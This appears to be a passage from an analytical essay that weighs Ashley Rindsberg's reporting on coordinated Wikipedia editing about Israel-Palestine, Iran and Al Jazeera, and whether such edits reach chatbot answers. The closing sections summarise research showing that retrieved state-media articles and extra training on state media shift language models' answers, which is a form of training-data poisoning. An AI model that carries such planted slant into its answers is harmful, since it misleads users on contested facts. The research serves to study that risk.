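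Rindsberg argues that coordination needn't be explicit to break Wikipedia's rules. Editors "don't have to be like on an email chain," he told the Atlas Society. This broader definition makes his accusation easier to prove but much less serious. Most readers will take "coordinated campaign" to mean that the 40 editors arranged their edits. If it only means that they agreed and supported one another, it describes every long-running faction on the site.

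The best evidence for telling the two apart would be messages in which one editor asks another to turn up. Without such messages, a researcher could check whether the 40 appeared together more often, or more quickly, than equally active editors who followed the same articles, and whether they arrived at articles they had never edited just when an ally needed a vote. The pro-Israel editors would be an obvious comparison group. Omer Benjakob, an Israeli journalist, described two opposing camps in a stalemate as early as 2020, according to *Wikipedia and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, a copy of Wikipedia's own article.

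Evidence that editors gave the Arbitration Committee in late 2024 also suggests factions. Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, summarised some of it for The Signpost. One editor studied 12 discussions on the talk page for "Zionism" and found the same people arguing for months, as well as major problems with "sockpuppets", extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several. Another looked at proposals to rename articles and found that editors voted in line with their views of the conflict.

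In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that at least 30 editors were acting in concert and were at least twice as active as comparable groups. But dedicated editors can be that active without coordinating. The ADL also had its own quarrel with Wikipedia, whose editors had decided in 2024 that the ADL wasn't a reliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

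### Tech for Palestine

There is direct evidence that a second group coordinated. Tech for Palestine, an activist organisation, ran a channel about Wikipedia on the chat platform Discord from February to September 2024. Rindsberg described it in the October article as a "separate but complementary" campaign. A source who had joined the channel took screenshots, and Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) describes 244 pages of them.

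The screenshots show people asking for edits, which then appear. An organiser kept a table that matched articles to editors. The organiser also supplied a ready-made sentence for the biographies of celebrities who had signed a letter urging a ceasefire in Gaza, and asked for five volunteers to add ceasefire resolutions to articles about cities. The channel affected at least 114 articles. Many of the additions were minor, such as a few lines about the supermarket chain Lidl mislabelling Israeli produce, and other editors later removed some of them.

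The Arbitration Committee ruled on this separately on 9 December 2024. It banned the channel's "resident Wikipedia expert" from the site and gave a second editor a topic ban. Two more editors lost the right to edit restricted articles, although one had no apparent connection with the channel. The expert had denied canvassing. Because the Committee relied on private evidence, outsiders can't check its reasoning.

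Rindsberg told Weiss that his article had led to investigations, but it probably didn't start this one. By his own account, a blog had already exposed the channel and its members had abandoned the project. An editor who had seen the channel's full contents told Jewish Journal that the Committee took more than three months to rule on the evidence, which would mean it had the material by early September.

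Others have since treated the two groups as one. Ynet's *Wikipedia has become a battlefield, and Israel is losing the fight* says Tech for Palestine employs dozens of senior editors who changed about 10,000 entries. Rindsberg's own article doesn't support that claim, which attributes the 40 editors' article count to the organisation.

### Did the article lead to the January 2025 bans?

The Committee closed its main case on Israel-Palestine articles in January 2025. It gave eight editors indefinite topic bans, which they could appeal after 12 months. Six were from the pro-Palestinian side, and Rindsberg had included all six in his 40. The other two were from the pro-Israel side.

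Rindsberg claimed credit for the bans within days, writing in Pirate Wires (2025) that they resulted from an inquiry "launched after" his investigation had documented the problem. But a referral asking the Committee to examine editors' behaviour in this subject is dated 17 August 2024, almost ten weeks before he published his investigation.

The complaint predated the article, but the Committee took up the full case only afterwards. Bluerasberry, Bri and QuicoleJR (2024) reported in *Open letter to WMF about court case breaks one thousand signatures*, published in The Signpost, that by mid-November arbitrators had effectively rejected a public request for a case about covert canvassing. At about the same time, the arbitrators opened motions for a case on how specific editors behaved towards one another. The publicity may have made them more willing to act, but the sequence alone doesn't show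 that.

The rulings support part of what he wrote. One arbitrator, who had looked at the evidence and voted to ban one of the six, made the serious criticism that the editor showed "a pattern of editing that puts ideological interests above the project's interests". But the Committee rules on conduct, not accuracy. Rindsberg also wrote that the six had "engaged in coordinated editing", while the findings he quoted were about disruption. The Committee sanctioned editors on both sides, which fits a feud between factions at least as well as a campaign by one of them.

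The Committee came closest to removing someone from the site in the case of an editor who wasn't one of the six. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reported that arbitrators voted 8–6 against an immediate site ban and settled on a suspended one. The arbitrators also created a penalty that limits an editor to no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days on pages about the Arab-Israeli conflict. This would restrict people who edit little else, whichever side they are on.

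### The House inquiry

On 27 August 2025, two Republicans in the US House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. The next day, Solana told Pirate Wires readers that Rindsberg's October article had "in large part" triggered the inquiry.

The letter that opened the inquiry doesn't support Solana's claim. In it, the House Oversight Committee (2025) cited three documents: the ADL's report, an Atlantic Council study of pro-Kremlin propaganda, and a letter from the Wikimedia Foundation's general counsel. Comer and Mace didn't mention Rindsberg or Pirate Wires. Members of Congress also relied on the ADL in an earlier letter to the Foundation, sent in April (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025). Rindsberg may have influenced the inquiry indirectly, since he made a very similar accusation five months before the ADL did, but Solana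 gave no evidence for the words "in large part".

Besides policies and statistics, Comer and Mace asked for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against. Those editors had broken a website's rules, often under pseudonyms, and giving their identities to Congress would be a far heavier penalty than a topic ban. It could also deter other volunteers from editing contentious articles.

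### Charlie Kirk and the charge of stoking outrage

The sharpest criticism of this kind of reporting followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A Fox News opinion piece accused Wikipedia's editors of pushing a left-wing narrative about him. It began with the first sentence of Kirk's Wikipedia article, which called him "right-wing", and argued that comparable figures on the left got no equivalent label.

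Molly White, a writer and longtime Wikipedia editor, mocked "Ashley Rindsberg and Fox News" for their anger at a list of views that Kirk had promoted in public. She has a point, since an article about a political activist has to include his politics, but her answer doesn't deal with the complaint about labels. If Wikipedia calls activists on the right "right-wing" in the first sentence and leaves equivalent labels off activists on the left, that is a bias, even when every label is accurate. Checking a few hundred biographies could settle whether Wikipedia does this.

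In Slate that month, Stephen Harrison, a journalist who covers Wikipedia, made the broader accusation that such work aims to stoke outrage. His targets included The Free Press, an American online publication that Rindsberg has also written for. In a passage that White quoted, Harrison pointed out that within a day of Kirk's death volunteers had protected Kirk's Wikipedia article from edits suggesting he "deserved it", and deleted such edits within minutes or seconds. He wrote that The Free Press hadn't covered that, and concluded that right-wing media weren't "actually interested in explaining how the site works".

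Harrison is right about the selection, since a reader who knew Wikipedia only through Rindsberg's articles would learn a lot about its failures but almost nothing about the routine work that prevents them. The charge about motive fits Rindsberg less well. In his August 2024 article, he explains at length the sourcing rules, the ratings and how topic bans work, and he calls Wikipedia an "odds-defying wonder of human achievement".

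## What does he say about Wikipedia and AI, and what is the evidence?

In 2024, when Rindsberg explained why Wikipedia mattered, he talked mostly about Google. By the end of 2025 he was talking about AI as well. He argues that a few editors can shape the answers millions of people get from language models, and that those people have no idea where the answers came from. He has found some articles that deserve a closer look, and other researchers have shown that chatbots cite Wikipedia often. But he hasn't tested whether any of the edits he objects to changed a model's answers.

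### NeutralPOV

Rindsberg probably founded NeutralPOV in the second half of 2025. Solana didn't mention it when he praised Rindsberg's reporting to Pirate Wires readers in late August, but Rindsberg was writing about its work by December. Its other name, NPOV, is the abbreviation Wikipedia's editors use for their neutral point of view policy, so the name is also a criticism of Wikipedia.

Reletter's *NPOV*, a newsletter directory entry, describes a weekly with free and paid subscriptions. The four recent issues it lists are all about Wikipedia or Wikimedia Commons, its library of images and video. Two are about Iran, and two are about people Rindsberg thinks Wikipedia's editors treated unfairly.

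### The argument about AI

Rindsberg makes the argument most fully in *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives* (2026), a Cipher Brief article he wrote with Toby Dershowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). In their account, one editor or a handful comes to dominate a Wikipedia entry. Google then uses the entry's text in the answers it displays, and AI developers train their models on it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the subject does not see the talk-page arguments or who won them.

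That last point applies more to training than to retrieval. With retrieval, a user can often follow a link to the article, open its history and find the dispute, though few people will.

Others were making the same case by then. In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI & Crypto Czar", called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and complained that it had become a trusted source for training AI. White replied that no one was forcing AI companies to train on it. That is a good answer to anyone who wants volunteers to rewrite articles for AI companies, but it is less help to chatbot users, who didn't choose the training data.

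Wikipedia's defenders also think it matters to AI. In *The Right-Wing Attack on Wikipedia*, DiResta (2025) wrote that conservatives want to dethrone Wikipedia because it is widely used to train AI models. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of Wikipedia propagandists have slanted, and whether models trained on it pick up that slant.

### Iranian state media

Iran was Rindsberg's first big example. In January 2026, when the Iranian government was killing protesters and had shut down the internet, he discussed Wikipedia's role on *Wikipedia Wars* (2026), an episode of FDD's podcast Foreign Podicy. NeutralPOV also reported that Wikimedia Commons hosted thousands of images and videos from Iranian state media.

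Copyright probably explains many of those files. Commons accepts only material that anyone may reuse, and several Iranian agencies release their photographs on those terms, while most Western agencies don't. The pictures can still do harm, because if a government keeps out foreign reporters and gives away its own photographs, its version of a protest will be the easiest to illustrate.

In the Daily Mail, Rindsberg wrote that he had found 29,000 examples of Wikipedia citing Iranian state media. According to *Investigation Claims Iranian Propaganda Reaches ChatGPT Through Wikipedia Pipeline*, an unsigned summary of the article, he argued that editors connected to the Iranian regime had removed mentions of Hamas's crimes and of human rights abuses, and that these changes reach ChatGPT through its training data.

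To check the figure of 29,000, The Jerusalem Post listed 21 websites that Iranian state bodies run or control, using American and European sanctions lists, academic work and discussions among Wikipedia's editors. Its reporters then used a program to retrieve every link to those sites from Wikipedia in four languages. They found 52,989 links in Persian, 17,557 in English, 7,341 in Arabic and 778 in Spanish, for a total of 78,665.

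The total is much larger than Rindsberg's, but it doesn't confirm his figure. The Post describes his data as English-only, and its own English count is about 40% lower than his. The Post doesn't mention this gap. He may have counted more outlets or included links on talk pages, or "examples" may mean something other than links.

The Post also says that Wikipedia "realistically" has closer to 100,000 such references, but it gives no calculation. Its "historical estimate", which allows for deleted edits, is 157,330, exactly double the count. Its maximum, which adds "indirect influence", is 275,327, or three and a half times the count. The Post doesn't justify either multiplier, and a count of citations can't measure influence that was never cited, so only the original count of 78,665 is worth repeating.

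Even that number is weak evidence of propaganda. The English article with the most links is a list of military equipment made in Iran, with 156. Others near the top cover the actor Shahab Hosseini and a season of Iran's football league. A state news agency is a good source for a football score but a worse one for the COVID-19 pandemic in Iran, an article with 75 links, because governments have reasons to understate deaths. English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles, so even if every link were in a different one, they would appear in about one article in 400. The Post concedes that not every citation is disinformation or the work of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force whose name it attaches to all 21 sites.

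The Post also quotes Rindsberg's allegation that editors are "copy-pasting text" from official sites into articles, which would be far more damaging if true. Counting links can't test this, but comparing the articles' wording with the sites' could.

The Post also found that suspicious edits clustered between 8am and 6pm Tehran time, and took this as a sign of people working shifts, though other people editing from Iran would also be awake then.

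The case is stronger for Persian Wikipedia, which has two-thirds of the links and a much smaller group of editors. The Post thinks 10 to 20 coordinated accounts could control its key articles. SOMO's *Wikipedia's challenges in Iran* introduces a report, written with the group Justice for Iran, on concerns that supporters of the Iranian state have used the Persian edition to spread disinformation and suppress dissent. openDemocracy's *Persian Wikipedia* describes a meeting at Iran's Ministry of Culture on applying "Wikipedia tactics in communications". If Iranian propaganda does reach AI through Wikipedia, Persian speakers are probably the most exposed to it.

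### Al Jazeera

The Cipher Brief article is about Wikipedia's coverage of Al Jazeera, a news network funded mostly by Qatar's government. Rindsberg and Dershowitz found that one pseudonymous account had written more than 40% of the current text of the main Al Jazeera article and more than 27% of the article on Al Jazeera English. The account had also written 68.2% of the article "Al Jazeera effect", which covers the network's influence on Arab politics and media, and made 71 of the 83 edits to that page in the first five months of 2026.

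A large share of the text isn't evidence of bias, since a single enthusiast often writes most of an article that nobody else cares about. What the account changed matters more:

- In October 2023 it moved the demand by four Arab governments that Qatar close Al Jazeera out of the introduction to the article on the Arabic channel, and put praise for the network's journalism at the top.
- In November 2023 it took the names of senior Qataris, including the chairman, a member of the royal family, out of the main article's introduction.
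- In June 2024 it removed the "state media" label from Al Jazeera English, on the ground that "partial funding" by Qatar wasn't enough.
- In September 2025 it undid another editor's description of the network as "essentially state media".
- On one day in January 2026 it deleted about 6,500 words on funding, governance and editorial policy.

These edits all make Al Jazeera look more independent, and some are hard to defend. "Partial funding" is an odd description of a network whose former director general told the BBC that "90% maybe" of its budget came from the Qatari government. The "Al Jazeera effect" article also says in Wikipedia's own voice that there is a "broad consensus" that the network revolutionised Arab television news. Critics of Al Jazeera would dispute this flattering picture, and Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy is meant to address such disputes.

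Other parts of the case are weaker. Rindsberg and Dershowitz object that the account rewrote a passage on an American foreign-agent ruling so that it applied only to AJ+, Al Jazeera's digital outlet. But they themselves say that AJ+ is the outlet the Justice Department ordered to register. They also complain that the phrase "primarily funded by Qatar" has been "softened", but the current article, which they quote at the start, says "primarily funded by the government of Qatar".

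Wikipedia's editors found another mistake. Rindsberg and Dershowitz wrote that Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, ranks Qatar "among the world's least free for journalism". Bri and Kolbe (2026), in *Who won a 14th century battle*, a column in The Signpost, found that Qatar ranked 75th, in the top half of the table and 41 places above Israel. They warned readers that the two writers had "their own agendas and blind spots". They also said the edits "may well be worth studying" but didn't study them, so their reply damages the article's credibility more than its main finding. Rindsberg and Dershowitz could have supported their point by citing Freedom House, an American research group that rates Qatar's media environment "Not Free".

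They also accuse Wikipedia of "citogenesis", in which a journalist copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the journalist as proof. Their example, the claim that Al Jazeera enjoys an "unprecedented margin of freedom", isn't citogenesis because it came from a paper by Mohamed Zayani, not from Wikipedia. Zayani is a scholar at Georgetown University's Qatari-funded campus in Doha, which is a good reason to attribute the claim to him by name.

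### Who is behind the account?

Rindsberg and Dershowitz admit that no public evidence directly links the account to Qatar's government, Al Jazeera or a contractor for either. They still call the inference "strong" and suggest that the account might be a team in Doha's information ministry.

Their evidence is mostly about timing. Somebody registered the account in November 2022, ten days before the World Cup in Qatar by their count (it was eight), made a few minor edits and then left it alone for nine months. The owner returned on 25 October 2023 with a comment about the Hamas attack, listing what they saw as Israel's responsibility for the violence, and two days later started editing about Al Jazeera. This would be consistent with a Qatari operation, but equally with a private person who was angry about Gaza and liked Al Jazeera's coverage of it. The article also treats the owner's payment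 of $37 to read Zayani's paper as suspicious, although people spend more than that on hobbies.

The Cipher Brief article cites a better reason for suspicion. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that the public relations firm Portland Communications had run a covert editing operation for clients linked to Qatar. So Qatari interests have paid for this kind of work before, but showing that they paid for it here would require evidence of a payment, a message or a technical link between this account and a known one.

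Rindsberg and Dershowitz propose four changes. Editors who make many substantive changes to articles about state-funded media would have to prove their identity privately to the Wikimedia Foundation. Wikipedia would automatically review politically sensitive articles when one editor had written more than, say, 40% of the text. Anyone who deleted material on procedural grounds might have to link to an agreement on the talk page. And the rules on paid editing would apply to accounts that behaved like paid editors, even if they had not declared any payment.

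The automatic review seems worth trying, since it would take few resources and wouldn't presume guilt. The rule on deletions would probably backfire, because it would make adding text easier than removing it, and paid editors mostly want to add flattering text. Looking for accounts that seem paid would flag many innocent people, because one of the proposed warning signs is "procedural sophistication", which any experienced editor has.

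Requiring editors to prove their identity is the most dangerous proposal, because a government can demand even a private list of names. Members of Congress have already asked for some editors' identities. The Foundation is more worried about protecting its volunteers. Bri and Smallbones noted in *Battle for a soul*, another Signpost column, that the Foundation was enlarging its human rights team for that purpose. Its chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, accepts that the site is in a battle for its existence.

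### Do the edits change what AI models say?

Rindsberg and Dershowitz state that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, draw heavily on Wikipedia when someone asks what Al Jazeera is, but they don't report any answers from either one. A researcher could easily test whether the edits affect answers through retrieval by giving a model the article as it stood before the account's first edit, asking it some questions, and then repeating them with the current version. Effects through training are harder to test, because two models trained on text from different years will differ in many other ways.

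FDD had already published a related study, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026). In October and November 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. Some questions were neutral and others were slanted towards one side, but all ended with "Cite your sources." State-aligned outlets appeared in 57% of the responses.

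That figure depends partly on which outlets FDD's own experts classified as state-aligned. They included Al Jazeera, the third most cited source, but not the BBC. The instruction to cite sources also makes links more likely than in an ordinary conversation.

Siskind measured links, not what the models had learned in training or whether a source had changed an answer. One of her examples suggests that a chatbot can cite a source without adopting its figures. ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline put the "no-go zones" at 70%. She reasonably treats the mismatch as a danger to users who click through, but Rindsberg describes a different danger.

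The study is more useful on Wikipedia. FDD reports that Wikipedia was the most cited source, with 556 citations, and that 80% of the questions produced at least one Wikipedia citation. That supports Rindsberg's claim that chatbots rely on Wikipedia for contentious subjects. But FDD didn't check whether the cited articles were biased, and instead relied on critics of Wikipedia, including the ADL in its report on the 30 editors.

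*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that retrieved text can change an answer. The researchers asked four language models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and supplied them with retrieved articles from state media. When the articles came from one country's state media, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, but the study shows the effect that Rindsberg's theory depends on.

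Li and colleagues also compared state media with Wikipedia, measuring models' accuracy by their agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, while retrieving state media reduced it in eight of 16. Models given Wikipedia articles should score well on this measure, so the experiment doesn't test whether Wikipedia is right about Crimea or Al Jazeera.

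How quickly editors fix a mistake also matters when a chatbot uses retrieval. In July 2026 the Wikipedia article on François Letexier, a French World Cup referee, falsely identified him as Jewish for up to eight hours after a controversial match. Bri and Smallbones confirmed the incident and noted that Rindsberg had written a similar story for The Free Press. A chatbot that looked up Letexier during those hours could have repeated the falsehood. The Al Jazeera edits are more likely to reach users because some have lasted for years.

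*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, is the most thorough work on training, with six studies published in *Nature* and summarised on a companion website. They took Llama 2, a model anyone can download, and trained it further on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

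*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, also reports signs of the same effect in commercial models. Human judges compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. This is what one would expect if Chinese state media were responsible, but other differences between Chinese and English text could also explain it.

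So propaganda in training data can change a model's answers. But Waight and colleagues added thousands of documents, mostly slanted in one direction, at the end of training, when other text couldn't dilute them. Rindsberg is worried about a few altered articles among billions of pages. Those articles could still have an effect, since developers may give Wikipedia extra weight, but nobody has measured it.

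The study uses Wikipedia only as a comparison. It found that a large public set of training data contained about 41 times as many Chinese documents matching state media as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. A government that publishes on that scale has little need to edit Wikipedia to influence AI models.

The same may be true of Qatar. Li and colleagues found 3.58 million English pages from Qatari state media, presumably most of them Al Jazeera's, in a public collection of web text that developers use for training. All state media together made up only about 0.2% of the English pages in 2025, but Qatar ranked eighth of 136 countries. Al Jazeera is free to read and lets AI companies' software access its site, while many Western newspapers have paywalls or block that software. Even if Wikipedia's editors reversed every edit described in the Cipher Brief article, developers could still train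 models on Al Jazeera directly and chatbots could still cite it.

Siskind's remedy would address this more directly. She wants AI companies to list state-aligned outlets themselves, label them and rank them lower. That would in effect be another reliable sources list, but companies would make the decisions instead of volunteers, and there would be no public talk page where anyone could dispute them.
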